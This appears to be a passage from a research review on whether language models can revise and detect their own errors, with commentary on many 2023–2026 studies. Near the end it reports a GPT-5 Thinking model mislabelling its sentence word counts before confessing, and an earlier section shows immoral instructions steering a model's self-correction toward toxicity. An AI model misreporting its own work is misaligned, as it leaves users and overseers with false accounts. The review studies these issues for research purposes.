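Here z is an internal state with several components, and b is a constant push, not a sensor bias. If every eigenvalue of A has magnitude below 1, disturbances die away. Setting z(t+1) equal to z(t) and leaving out the noise gives the resting point z* = (I − A)^(−1)·b, where I is the identity matrix. With a single component, A = 0.5 and b = 1.5, z* is 3, as in the overheated room example. For a yes-or-no question, some values of z lead to "yes" and others to "no", and the stability condition does not guarantee that z* leads to the correct answer.

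Okutomi tested whether confident errors are fragile in three open-weight models: Llama-3.1-8B, a version of DeepSeek-R1 based on it, and Qwen2.5-7B. The test adds a little random noise to the numbers that represent the question and measures how far the model's internal state moves, relative to the size of the noise. If confident errors are fragile, the state should move further on questions the model gets confidently wrong.

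Final-layer sensitivity hardly differed between questions with confidently correct answers and those with confidently wrong answers. It was 16.82 and 17.11 respectively for Llama, 14.98 and 15.26 for DeepSeek, and 4.51 on both for Qwen. In a related analysis in the earlier paper, the differences for Llama and Qwen were within 10% with reasonable confidence, but the DeepSeek result was inconclusive. Prompting the model to check itself cut average sensitivity from 16.97 to 10.15 in Llama, with a similar fall in DeepSeek and a small one in Qwen. Okutomi treats this as a sign of stability, not of better calibration.

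The comparison has a serious weakness, because the labels "confidently correct" and "confidently wrong" come from the answers of a different model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini. Llama may well have answered some of the "wrong" questions correctly, which would blur any real difference between the groups. The test also can't show whether a fixed point exists, or whether the state would return to it, because it measures only how far the state moves in a single pass.

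Okutomi offers two possible mechanisms. Very large internal values may make a small disturbance relatively unimportant, or the model may compress its representation so much that it loses the distinction between true and false. Okutomi writes that the results "motivate, but do not establish" these explanations. That seems right, and the same caution should apply to the claim that these models have false fixed points.

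The experiments on abstention are easier to interpret. Okutomi gave gpt-4.1-mini 532 yes-or-no factual questions under three sets of instructions and asked for its confidence each time. A wrong answer with at least 80% stated confidence counted as confidently wrong.

| Instructions | Questions answered | Accuracy when answering | Correct answers, out of all questions | Confidently wrong, out of all questions |
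| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answer | 100% | 63.9% | 63.9% | 21.1% |
| Abstain if the question is too vague | 42.7% | 74.4% | 31.8% | 2.8% |
| Check yourself, then answer or abstain | 57.1% | 67.4% | 38.5% | 6.4% |

Self-checking removed more than two thirds of the confidently wrong answers, but also about 40% of the correct ones. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose by only 3.5 points, so the model was not especially good at choosing which questions to skip. Whether self-checking is worthwhile depends on the penalty for abstaining. Under Okutomi's scoring rule, that penalty is 0.25, the same as for an answer with 50% confidence, and self-checking scores slightly better than always answering. If the penalty is raised to 0.40, it scores worse.

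A stricter procedure, C3-R, lets the model answer only if its confidence is above a threshold and it reports none of several specified problems, such as missing data or an answer that changed under criticism. On 335 questions not used to set the threshold, one version answered only 13.4%, and 80% of those answers were correct. Another version answered about half, and 49.7% of its answers were correct. Both versions were confidently wrong on 1.5% of questions, but the second also answered about a quarter of all questions wrongly, nearly always with lower stated confidence.

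Okutomi also tested which measurements could predict where self-checking would help across 11 subject areas. Two measures that used only the model's stated confidence had almost no correlation with the benefit (−0.07 and −0.04). The model's error rate, which requires an answer key, had a correlation of 0.85. With so few subject areas, the true values of the first two correlations could be strongly positive or negative. Still, we would expect this pattern if the errors were stable, because an auditor would then need information from outside the model to find them.

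## Language models revising their own answers

When a user types "check your answer", a language model has to act as sensor, controller and plant at once. The request contains no information about where an error is, or whether there is one. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction, meaning revision without information from outside the model. Revision improves overall accuracy only if it corrects more wrong answers than it introduces.

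### The two-rate model

Suppose a model answers a large set of questions, gets a share p of them right, and then revises every answer. The correction rate c is the share of wrong answers that the revision makes right. The corruption rate q is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Accuracy after the revision is the right answers that survived plus the wrong ones that the model fixed:

p(t+1) = p(t)·(1 − q) + (1 − p(t))·c

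Accuracy stops changing when the losses, p·q, equal the gains, (1 − p)·c. That happens at p* = c/(c + q). Subtracting p* from both sides of the equation gives

p(t+1) − p* = (1 − c − q)·(p(t) − p*)

This has the same form as the thermostat equation, with a gain of c + q. Both rates are shares, so the gain always lies between 0 and 2, and the loop converges unless both rates are 0 or both are 1. Convergence is therefore almost no evidence in a model's favour, and the model should be judged on its resting accuracy instead.

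If a model corrects 30% of its wrong answers in each round (c = 0.30) and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones (q = 0.05), its accuracy settles at 0.30/0.35, or 85.7%. Each round shrinks the gap between its current accuracy and that level to 65% of its previous size. Over three rounds, a model that starts at 70% improves to 75.5%, 79.1% and 81.4%, while one that starts at 95% falls to 91.8%, 89.6% and 88.3%.

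Individual answers keep changing even after accuracy levels off. At 85.7% accuracy, each further round would correct about 43 of every 1,000 answers and make about 43 correct ones wrong.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same result in other symbols. They write CL, for confidence level, where this section has 1 − q, and CS, for critique score, where it has c. Their formula is

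Acc_t = Upp − α^t·(Upp − Acc_0), with Upp = CS/(1 − CL + CS) and α = CL − CS

Substituting the two rates gives Upp = c/(c + q) and α = 1 − c − q. (This α is unrelated to an agent's drift rate.) "Upp" stands for upper bound, but it is an upper bound only if the model's accuracy starts below it. When Llama3-8B was asked "Are you sure?" about grade-school maths problems, its accuracy started above Upp and fell towards it.

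To test the formula, the researchers estimated both rates from a single revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy across eight models and eight datasets, though the researchers did not test every combination. They also gave Llama3-8B sets of starting answers that were 0%, 20%, and so on up to 100% correct. Its final accuracy was the same regardless of how many starting answers were correct.

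Yang and colleagues' formula shows that self-correction has a limit, but the limit depends on the task and the prompt, and on some tasks it is close to 100%. Their statement that the theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction" therefore goes too far.

### The break-even condition

A revision raises accuracy when (1 − p)·c is greater than p·q, which means

c/q > p/(1 − p)

The right-hand side is 1 at 50% accuracy, 3 at 75%, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. So the more accurate the model already is, the more careful its revisions have to be.

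Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right and has a correction rate of 0.10. It fixes 5 of its 50 errors, so corrupting 5 of the 950 right answers would cancel the benefit. The break-even corruption rate is therefore 5/950, or about 0.5%. At 70% accuracy, the same correction rate fixes 30 errors, and the break-even corruption rate is 4.3%. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that at 95% accuracy no correction rate can make up for a corruption rate above 1/19, because there aren't enough errors to fix.

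This helps explain a well-known early result. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a sample of 200 grade-school maths problems. It got 191 right at first and 183 after one round of self-correction. They did not report which answers had changed, but Reitich calculated the possible ranges from the totals. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so GPT-4 corrected between 0 and 9 of them and corrupted between 8 and 17 of the 191 right ones. The corruption rate was therefore between 4.2% and 8.9%, but the correction rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

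In another run, Huang and colleagues let GPT-4 revise only the nine answers they knew were wrong, and the score rose to 195. Since GPT-4 couldn't change any right answers, it must have fixed four of the nine. The unguided run lost accuracy because GPT-4 replaced right answers with wrong ones.

### Where newer models fall

Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), tested seven models against the break-even condition on three datasets: GSM8K (grade-school math problems), MATH (competition math problems), and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning). Three models did not lose accuracy. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed level. According to the abstract, "GPT-5 and four others" lost accuracy, which would make eight models, so one of the counts must be wrong.

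The models that avoided a loss all had corruption rates below 0.5%, which Liu and Meng describe as a sharp boundary between helpful and harmful self-correction. This matches the break-even rate for a model with 95% accuracy and a correction rate of 0.10, but the break-even rate varies with both quantities. A model with 70% accuracy and a correction rate of 0.30 could corrupt nearly 13% of its right answers and still break even. The 0.5% boundary probably reflects how accurate these models already were on these datasets.

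Liu and Meng also tried a "verify-first" prompt, which has the model check its answer before revising it. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o-mini had a corruption rate of 2% and lost 6.2 points. (If 2% is the rate per round, the loss must have built up over at least four rounds, since one round could lose at most 2 points.) The new prompt cut the corruption rate to zero and turned the loss into a gain of 0.2 points, which is good evidence that corruption caused the loss. But such a small gain means that GPT-4o-mini was correcting hardly anything. The prompt made almost no difference to models that were below the boundary to begin with. Liu and Meng conclude that a prompt can prevent harm, but that a real gain needs a higher correction rate, which may take training.

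Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* They chose tasks on which they expected a second look to help, and report how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The table uses their figures to calculate both rates for DeepSeek V3.1. BBEH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of expert-level questions.

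| Task | Accuracy before and after | Correction rate c | Corruption rate q | Implied resting accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic formulas (SAT) | 78.6%, 92.7% | 68% | 0.5% | 99% |
| BBEH, open answers | 35.3%, 47.0% | 22% | 7% | 76% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 39.0%, 42.8% | 11% | 8% | 58% |
| HLE, multiple choice | 13.5%, 20.0% | 17% | 63% | 22% |

The last column extrapolates from a single revision, so it is only a rough guide.

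In the SAT task, the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding them is hard, but checking a proposed set is easy, which may be why the models changed so few right answers to wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro went from 97% to 100%, so a high starting score doesn't rule out a gain. The prompts may also have affected the results, since the BBEH and HLE prompts asked for a written critique before the revision and the SAT prompt did not.

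The HLE result shows that a gain in accuracy can be a poor measure of the quality of the revisions. DeepSeek abandoned most of its right answers and still improved, because few of its first answers were right. Claude Haiku 4.5 also gained, from 11.0% to 13.5%, though that difference was not statistically significant. After revision, 23% of its right answers were still right, and 12% of its wrong answers had become right. If those two rates were equal, c + q would be 1, and the revised answer would be no more likely to be right when the first was right than when it was wrong. Haiku's c + q was 0.90, so its second answer was closer to a fresh attempt than to a correction.

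The two studies can be reconciled by how much room for improvement each one left. GPT-4 already scored 95% on its sample of GSM8K in 2023, so self-correction had little to fix there, while Stav and colleagues mostly used tasks with many errors remaining. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, also reports gains on complex reasoning, though these were limited for models that already reason at length. Simply asking a model to reason step by step was competitive with the correction methods in accuracy and cost.

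### Whether the rates carry over

Reitich's experiments suggest caution in reusing measured values of c and q on other tasks, because these rates depend on the revision step and the mix of tasks as well as the model.

In one experiment, a model solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after seeing another model's worked solution. The same two rates apply here, although this isn't intrinsic self-correction.

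| Revision | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers corrupted | Accuracy before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 sees Mistral's solution | 32 of 81 (40%) | 114 of 419 (27%) | 83.8%, 67.4% |
| Mistral sees Llama 3.2's solution | 263 of 327 (80%) | 10 of 173 (6%) | 34.6%, 85.2% |

Designers can use a measurement like this to avoid adding a step that lowers accuracy. In the first direction, the rates from two samples of problems predicted that the step would lower accuracy at every level of difficulty in a third sample. Accuracy was 85% without the step and would have fallen to 65% if the step had always been applied.

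The predictions were less reliable when the mix of problems changed. The problems were split equally among five levels of complexity. For Mistral with Llama's solutions, one pair of rates predicted accuracy on a new sample with an average error of 0.8 points. When Reitich reweighted that sample so that only one level counted, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to about 3.8 points.

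Real tasks don't come with complexity labels, so Reitich looked for a substitute on GSM8K, where one model wrote two answers and another chose between them. Of six features, including question length, the number of sentences in the question was the most informative. The choosing step lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on questions with six or more sentences and raised it on the rest. This result is worth following up but doesn't establish a rule, because Reitich picked the feature after comparing all six on the same data, and only 134 questions had six or more sentences.

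Even with the same model and tasks, the rates can change with what the model sees. Reitich took 357 programs that Llama 3.2 had written and that passed their tests, and asked it to revise them. It broke 28. When the request also included material from Mistral that was meant to help, it broke 100. (All the programs worked at the start, so the experiment can't show whether the extra material would have helped to repair broken ones.)

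### Whether the rates stay constant

The formula assumes that c and q are the same in every round. This may not hold, even if no individual question changes, because the easiest errors disappear first.

Suppose a model has 100 wrong answers and never corrupts a right one. In each round, it has a 60% chance of fixing each of 50 errors and no chance of fixing the other 50. The first revision corrects 30, so c appears to be 0.30. The second corrects 12 of the remaining 70, or 17%, and the third about 5 of 58, or 8%. A constant rate of 0.30 would predict about 66 corrections after three rounds and eventually all 100, but the actual total is 47 and can never exceed 50. The corruption rate can fall in the same way, as the model loses its least stable right answers first. A forecast from one round may therefore overestimate how much an improving model will gain and how much a worsening one will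 lose.

Yang and colleagues allow each question to have its own rates, but treat the averages as constant. They support this with measurements on Llama3-8B, where both averages barely moved from round to round. Their prompt asked the question again and showed only the latest answer, which probably makes constant rates more likely. A model that also sees its earlier attempts might become more or less likely to change its answer. Liu and Meng's paper, in a version titled *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?* (2026), defines both rates separately for each round, so a designer could check for such changes.

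Research on code suggests the opposite. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026), when models repaired their own code, most of their successes came in the first two passes. After that, they kept making similar changes in the same places. More reasoning did not break this pattern, and it made most models' patches worse. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, which covers GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, finds that recovery depends overwhelmingly on the task.

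*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) has examples of both kinds of problem. Llama 3.1 8B failed one programming problem three times before solving it in the third repair round. It failed another in all five attempts, and a few problems remained unsolved by any model. Models in this kind of experiment often see the results of running their code, so the rates aren't comparable with those for intrinsic self-correction. Still, if some errors are much easier to fix than others, we would expect this pattern of quick fixes followed by errors that persist.

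The formula also assumes that an answer's history doesn't affect how likely it is to change. Two wrong answers should have the same chance of correction, even if one was right a round ago. Reitich tested a version of this with two different steps in a row. Mistral answered again after seeing Llama's solution, and then a third model, Qwen 2.5, checked the result and replaced it if it seemed wrong. Within each sample, multiplying the rates of the two steps closely matched their combined effect on average, though the match was noticeably worse for some groups of problems. Predicting a new sample was harder. One set of rates for all problems overestimated final accuracy by 12 points on pairs of linear equations and by 11 on the most complex arithmetic. Separate rates for each group reduced those errors to 2 and 6 points, so differences between tasks accounted for much of the error here. Because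 the steps used different models, the experiment is only indirect evidence about one model revising itself repeatedly.

The safest course for a designer is to measure several rounds of revision on the intended tasks and record which answers changed as well as the total score.

### Convergence in moral self-correction

Some revision tasks have no right answer. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeated general instructions, such as a request to avoid stereotypes, for five or ten rounds on six tasks, including removing toxic language, reducing social bias and resisting attempts to elicit harmful content. They used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, for text and GPT-4 for tasks with images. Performance improved and then levelled off, usually after one round for multiple-choice questions and later for free text. On average, it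 levelled off within six rounds.

To find out why, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic language and compared the classifier's "non-toxic" direction with the model's internal state. As the model received repeated moral instructions, its internal state moved in that direction and then settled. Its uncertainty also fell, so its replies varied less from round to round. Changes in the internal state correctly predicted whether uncertainty would rise or fall about 83% of the time. The two are connected, but this doesn't establish which causes which.

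Liu and colleagues then replaced the moral instructions with immoral ones. The loop converged again, but towards toxicity. When they inserted immoral instructions only at rounds 2, 5 and 8, the internal state became more toxic at once, despite the moral instructions in between. They call the effect of the moral instructions irreversible, but that seems the wrong word, since a single contrary instruction can undo it. The current instructions determine where the loop converges, so its convergence is not evidence that the instructions are good.

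The results also cover at most ten rounds for most tasks, so they show a pattern but don't guarantee convergence. Liu and colleagues excluded reasoning tasks because researchers still disagree about whether self-correction works on them.

### Measuring overshoot and oscillation

*CyberCorrect*, the system that writes self-correction in control-theory notation, tries to measure how a loop behaves on the way to its final answer. Its error detector gives each draft a severity score between 0 and 1. The score combines disagreement among five sampled solutions, the model's stated confidence, and a check that each step follows from the one before. The paper then defines three measures over a set of tasks:

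- The convergence rate is the share of tasks in which the score changes by less than 0.05 in the final round.
- The overshoot rate is the share in which the score rises by more than 0.1 in any round.
- The oscillation rate is the share in which the model changes its answer and then changes it back.

If a revision raises the score by more than 0.1, the system restores the previous draft. It also stops when the score settles or the answers start to alternate, and after three rounds in any case.

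The first two measures depend on the detector, not on whether the answer is right. A loop stuck on a serious error counts as converged because its score has stopped changing. If all five samples make the same mistake, the severity score may be low from the start. The overshoot rate of 22.7% for a plain "please reconsider" prompt means that the detector's score rose at some point in 22.7% of tasks, but the paper interprets it as meaning that nearly one in four corrections made the output worse.

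One of the paper's examples has the same problem. A shop takes 20% off a price and then another 15% off the reduced price. The model added the two discounts and answered 35%, but the right answer is 32%. When given a general request to reconsider, it came back to 35%. The paper calls this a classic overshoot, but a wrong answer that the model returns to after being challenged looks more like a false fixed point.

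On the paper's own benchmark of 440 tasks, CyberCorrect raised accuracy from 58.4% to 79.8%, while the best competing method, Chain-of-Verification, reached 73.6%. CyberCorrect's overshoot was 8.2%, which is 41% lower than Chain-of-Verification's 13.9%. The paper doesn't report corruption rates, but if every method began with the same first answers, we can use its accuracy figures and correction rates to estimate them at 12.3% for CyberCorrect and 15.5% for Chain-of-Verification, a reduction of only about a fifth. CyberCorrect probably does protect right answers better, but by much less than the 41% reduction in overshoot. This difference isn't surprising, because CyberCorrect decides which drafts to keep using the same severity score that is used to measure overshoot.

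The benchmark also favours the system. GPT-4 wrote the tasks and was the main model under test. Most tasks contain one planted error from one of three types, and the controller has repair instructions for only those types. The researchers chose the detector's weights using a tenth of the same benchmark, although they report that other weights made little difference. On two public datasets, MATH and StrategyQA, the lead over Chain-of-Verification shrank from 6.2 points to 3.2. CyberCorrect also needed an average of 14.7 model calls per task. Taking the majority answer from five independent attempts, without revision, needed 5 calls and reached 67.5% on the paper's benchmark.

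## How well models detect their own errors

A model's correction rate does not show how well it detects its errors. A model that corrects 30% of its wrong answers may notice few of them and fix nearly all of those, or notice nearly all of them and fix few. To measure detection separately, researchers can treat the model as a sensor and ask it whether each answer is right before it changes anything. The hit rate is the share of wrong answers that the model flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that it flags.

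### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector catches 80% of errors and flags 5% of correct answers. If a model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right, the detector will flag, on average, 40 of the 50 wrong answers and 47.5 of the right ones, so more than half of its flags will be false alarms. That share depends heavily on how accurate the model is.

| Model's accuracy | True alarms per 1,000 answers | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
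| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 240 | 35 | 87% |
| 95% | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
| 99% | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |

With a hit rate h, a false-alarm rate f and accuracy p, true alarms outnumber false ones only if h/f exceeds p/(1 − p). This is the same as the break-even condition for revisions, with h and f in place of c and q. Here h/f is 16, so false alarms outnumber true ones once accuracy passes 94.1%.

The detector is still useful when the model answers 95% of questions correctly, since 98.9% of the answers it doesn't flag are right. A false alarm only wastes time if the model looks again and keeps its answer. If the second look fixes half of the 40 flagged errors, it can make up to 20 of the flagged right answers (42%) wrong without lowering overall accuracy.

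### Detection, location and repair

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) distinguishes between detecting that a solution is wrong, locating the faulty step, and repairing the solution. Li gave three older models 500 of the harder grade-school maths problems from GSM8K and tested each model on its own wrong solutions.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong solutions | Detected | Repaired without a hint | Repaired with the model's own hint |
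| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 17 (57%) | 5 (17%) | 8 (27%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 137 (82%) | 45 (27%) | 26 (15%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 15 (10%) | 43 (29%) | 19 (13%) |

Better detection did not lead to better repair. GPT-3.5's error detection rate was eight times Haiku's, but it repaired slightly fewer errors. At least 28 of Haiku's 43 repairs were to solutions it had not flagged as wrong, presumably because it solved the problems again and got different answers. The prompts may explain some of the gap between detection and repair, since the detection prompt referred to "this solution" without mentioning who wrote it, while the repair prompt used "your previous solution".

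Li tested detection only on wrong solutions. GPT-3.5 caught 82% of them, a hit rate similar to the one in the example above, but a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%. We therefore can't tell whether GPT-3.5 is good at telling wrong solutions from right ones or just calls most solutions wrong. Li's test of repeated checking and solving has the same problem. Over three rounds, the procedure repaired up to 68% of GPT-3.5's errors and 61% of Haiku's, but we don't know how many right answers it would have spoiled.

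Li did not measure how accurately the models located errors. The hints came from the models' own guesses about which step was wrong, so bad guesses could explain why GPT-3.5 and Haiku did worse with hints. Li concludes that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's repairs rose from 5 to 8 with hints.

Li proposes the "error depth" hypothesis to explain why the most accurate model repaired the smallest share of its errors. Strong models make fewer errors, but their errors tend to be deeper, such as misreading the problem, and these are harder to fix than a slip in arithmetic. In Li's data, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation errors, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's.

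The hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence is weak. DeepSeek would have matched GPT-3.5 with three more repairs, and the 95% confidence interval for its repair rate runs from 6% to 35%. The models also classified their own errors, so the evidence depends partly on the ability being tested. Only 37% of Haiku's errors were calculation errors, so it should have repaired fewer than GPT-3.5 if the hypothesis fully explained the results.

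### Self-Correction Bench

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether a model responds differently to an error in its own reply than to the same error in a user's message. In one example, the user asks for 1 + 1. When Tsui started the model's reply with "The answer is 3" and let the model continue, it ended the reply without comment. When the user's message included the wrong answer along with the question, the model explained that the answer is 2.

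Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's output) / (accuracy with the same error in the user's message)

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right final answer. A blind spot of 0 means that the location makes no difference, and a blind spot of 1 means that the model never recovers from errors in its own output. Over 14 open-weight models without reasoning training, the average was 64.5%. The table gives their average accuracy on each of the three datasets.

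| Dataset | Error in model's output | Error in user's message | Error in model's output, followed by "Wait" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| Grade-school maths, with errors written by GPT-4.1 | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths, with errors from real model solutions | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can be large even when the difference in accuracy is small. Llama 3.1 8B scored 2% and 18% on the harder maths, a blind spot of 89%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43% and nearly 100% on the trivial questions, a much bigger difference but a smaller blind spot of 57%.

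The last column shows the effect of a correction marker, a word such as "Wait" or "However" that often introduces a change of mind. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, without any training. The models could evidently correct many of these errors but didn't do so without the marker. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so it can't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer, which a designer would need to know before adding the word to every reply.

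Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In several datasets used to train ordinary assistants, the median example has no correction markers. In two datasets generated by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170 markers. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets, its blind spot fell by 76%. Most of the drop came from the model correcting more errors in its own output, but its accuracy on errors in the user's message also fell on two of the three datasets.

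In a further experiment on two small models, Tsui measured how their internal state differed between the two versions of the test, then subtracted this difference while the model processed an error in its own output. On grade-school maths, Llama's accuracy rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, compared with 65.2% when the error was in the user's message. A random change of the same size had no effect. "Wait" hardly moved the internal state in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

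The two versions differ in more than who appears to have written the error. When the error is in the user's message, the model begins a new reply, but when the error is in its own output, the model continues that output without being asked to check it. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of these differences and limits the claim to conversational role, not authorship. The blind spot therefore doesn't predict what happens when a user types "check your answer", since that request starts a new turn.

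*Cross-Context Review* (2026) suggests having a model review its work in a new session, where the draft arrives as outside text. The paper doesn't measure whether this removes the blind spot. A new session also can't help with errors that the writer and the reviewer share.

### Planted errors and real ones

Models are much worse at catching their own errors than planted ones. Tsui collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them to the same models in a user's message. The models reached the right answer only 4.3% to 10.8% of the time, depending on the model and the source of the errors. Llama 3.1 8B scored about 10% on one set of its own maths errors, or 12% without the olympiad-level problems, but 65% on planted errors in grade-school maths. Some of this gap arises because the problems in the first set were harder.

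Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch, although a few of the corrections may have been lucky second attempts. The remaining errors have more than one possible explanation. The simplest is that a model often can't recognise its own error wherever it appears, because whatever caused the error also affects the check. If so, the 64.5% figure measures a real effect but is of little use for estimating how many everyday errors a prompt like "Wait" would fix.

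Training on planted errors seems to have the same limitation. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), researchers inserted errors into a model's reasoning and trained it to recognise and correct them. The model learned to correct the planted errors reliably but did not learn to correct its own, even on tasks where checking a step is much easier than producing one. Tsui's trained version of Llama also did better on planted errors, but Tsui did not report testing it on its own errors.

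### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, mostly don't show the gap. Tsui found that their blind spots were small and sometimes negative, meaning the model recovered more often from errors in its own output. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had blind spots of 11%, −3% and −5% on the three datasets. Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without reasoning, recovered from 89% of errors in its own output with reasoning and 4.5% without it.

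The newest models in Tsui's comparison date from 2025. Later models are hard to test because researchers can't write the beginning of a reply for most closed models. The comparison also used planted errors, so it doesn't show that reasoning models catch most of their own errors.

A model can reach the right final answer without openly correcting an error in its reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in the reasoning of several models. On grade-school problems, the R1 models gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases while the error stayed in their written reasoning. They explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B explicitly corrected it in 42.7% of cases, and in 81.9% on harder problems. Someone who read only an R1 model's written reasoning would therefore miss most of its recoveries.

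### A spectral theory of the blind spot

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. The model's internal state after each word is h(t), and the matrix J(t) describes how a small change in one state affects the next. Multiplying these matrices gives F, which describes how a small change at the start of a passage affects the state at its end. The spectral radius ρ is the largest magnitude of any eigenvalue of F. Their main claim is that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, because its own errors then persist and distort its later judgement.

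As in Okutomi's linear model, disturbances die away under repeated application of F exactly when ρ is below 1, and this part is standard mathematics.

The link to the blind spot is a conjecture, although the paper presents it as a theorem. The proof assumes that a model can detect a disturbance that fades but not one that persists. It doesn't derive this from a definition of detection, and one could just as well expect a fading disturbance to be harder to notice. The model also applies F only once, and a single application can magnify a disturbance even if the spectral radius ρ is small. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has a spectral radius of 0.5, but it turns a disturbance of size 1 in the second component into one of size about 10.

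In a second theorem, Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a correction marker works exactly when its relative effect on the internal state, κ, is greater than (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). Their theory predicts a blind spot only when ρ is 1 or more, but this threshold is then zero or negative, so any marker with an effect passes. They themselves call the threshold "vacuous" in this case. They explain the effect of "Wait" using ρ = 0.95, but under their first theorem, there is no blind spot to remove at that value. A more basic problem is that in the proof they derive the condition that κ must be below the threshold and then state the opposite.

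Petrova and Vejsiu estimate ρ at 1.31 and 1.22 for two ordinary models, with blind spots of 64.2% and 61.5%. For two models trained with reinforcement learning, they estimate ρ at 0.81 and 0.74, with blind spots of 9.8% and 7.4%. These four blind spots average 35.7%, but the paper's main results give 64.5% before any intervention, which is Tsui's average for 14 models. The reported 6.9% after "Wait" is exactly what Tsui's 89.3% reduction would give. Petrova and Vejsiu also claim to reproduce a curve from Li's study, but Li's paper doesn't contain that curve. Until someone repeats the measurements, they only weakly support the theory and its further claims that reinforcement learning works by lowering ρ and that the same rule covers image and video generators.

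### Can models report their internal states?

A model might also detect errors by monitoring its internal processing instead of rereading its text. Asking it to explain a mistake is a poor test of this, because it may make up the explanation. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six frontier models, finds that a model's explanation of its own error may not match how accurate and confident it is in other sessions.

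*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic that avoid this problem by creating an internal state with known content. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that a concept such as "bread" produces in a model, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered yes, named the concept, and detected the injection before the word appeared in its reply.

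Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings. None of the standard Claude models gave a false positive in 100 trials without an injection, though the true rate could still be up to about 3%. The results depended heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one. Just 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept.

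Later work found that open-weight models detect more than they normally report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and again with its tendency to refuse requests suppressed.

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before assistant training | about 40% | 42.3% |
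| Standard assistant | 10.8% | 0% |
| Assistant with refusal suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

These hits only require the model to detect an injection. It also named the injected concept in 4.6% of trials as a standard assistant and 24.1% with refusal suppressed. The first version shows why both the hit rate and the false alarm rate are necessary, since a 40% hit rate is meaningless if the model reports an injection just as often when there is none. The last version does detect injections, but the reliability of its alarms depends on how common injections are. About 90% of its alarms are true if half of all trials have an injection, but fewer than a third are if only 5% do.

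In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) raised the hit rate of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.3% to 39.9%, partly by showing it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms increased by 0.6%.

None of these experiments tests whether a model can sense that it is making a mistake, but one of Lindsey's comes close. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into Opus 4.1's reply, and the model later called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the matching concept into the model's activity from before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. A real error is more like the second case because the model's own processing produced it, which is another reason to doubt that planted errors are good substitutes for real ones.

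### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to make models more willing to report what they have done. A version of GPT-5 Thinking follows its answer with a "confession" that lists the instructions the answer should have followed and assesses whether it followed them. A separate scoring model rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer.

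In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", but the counts were wrong. It then admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

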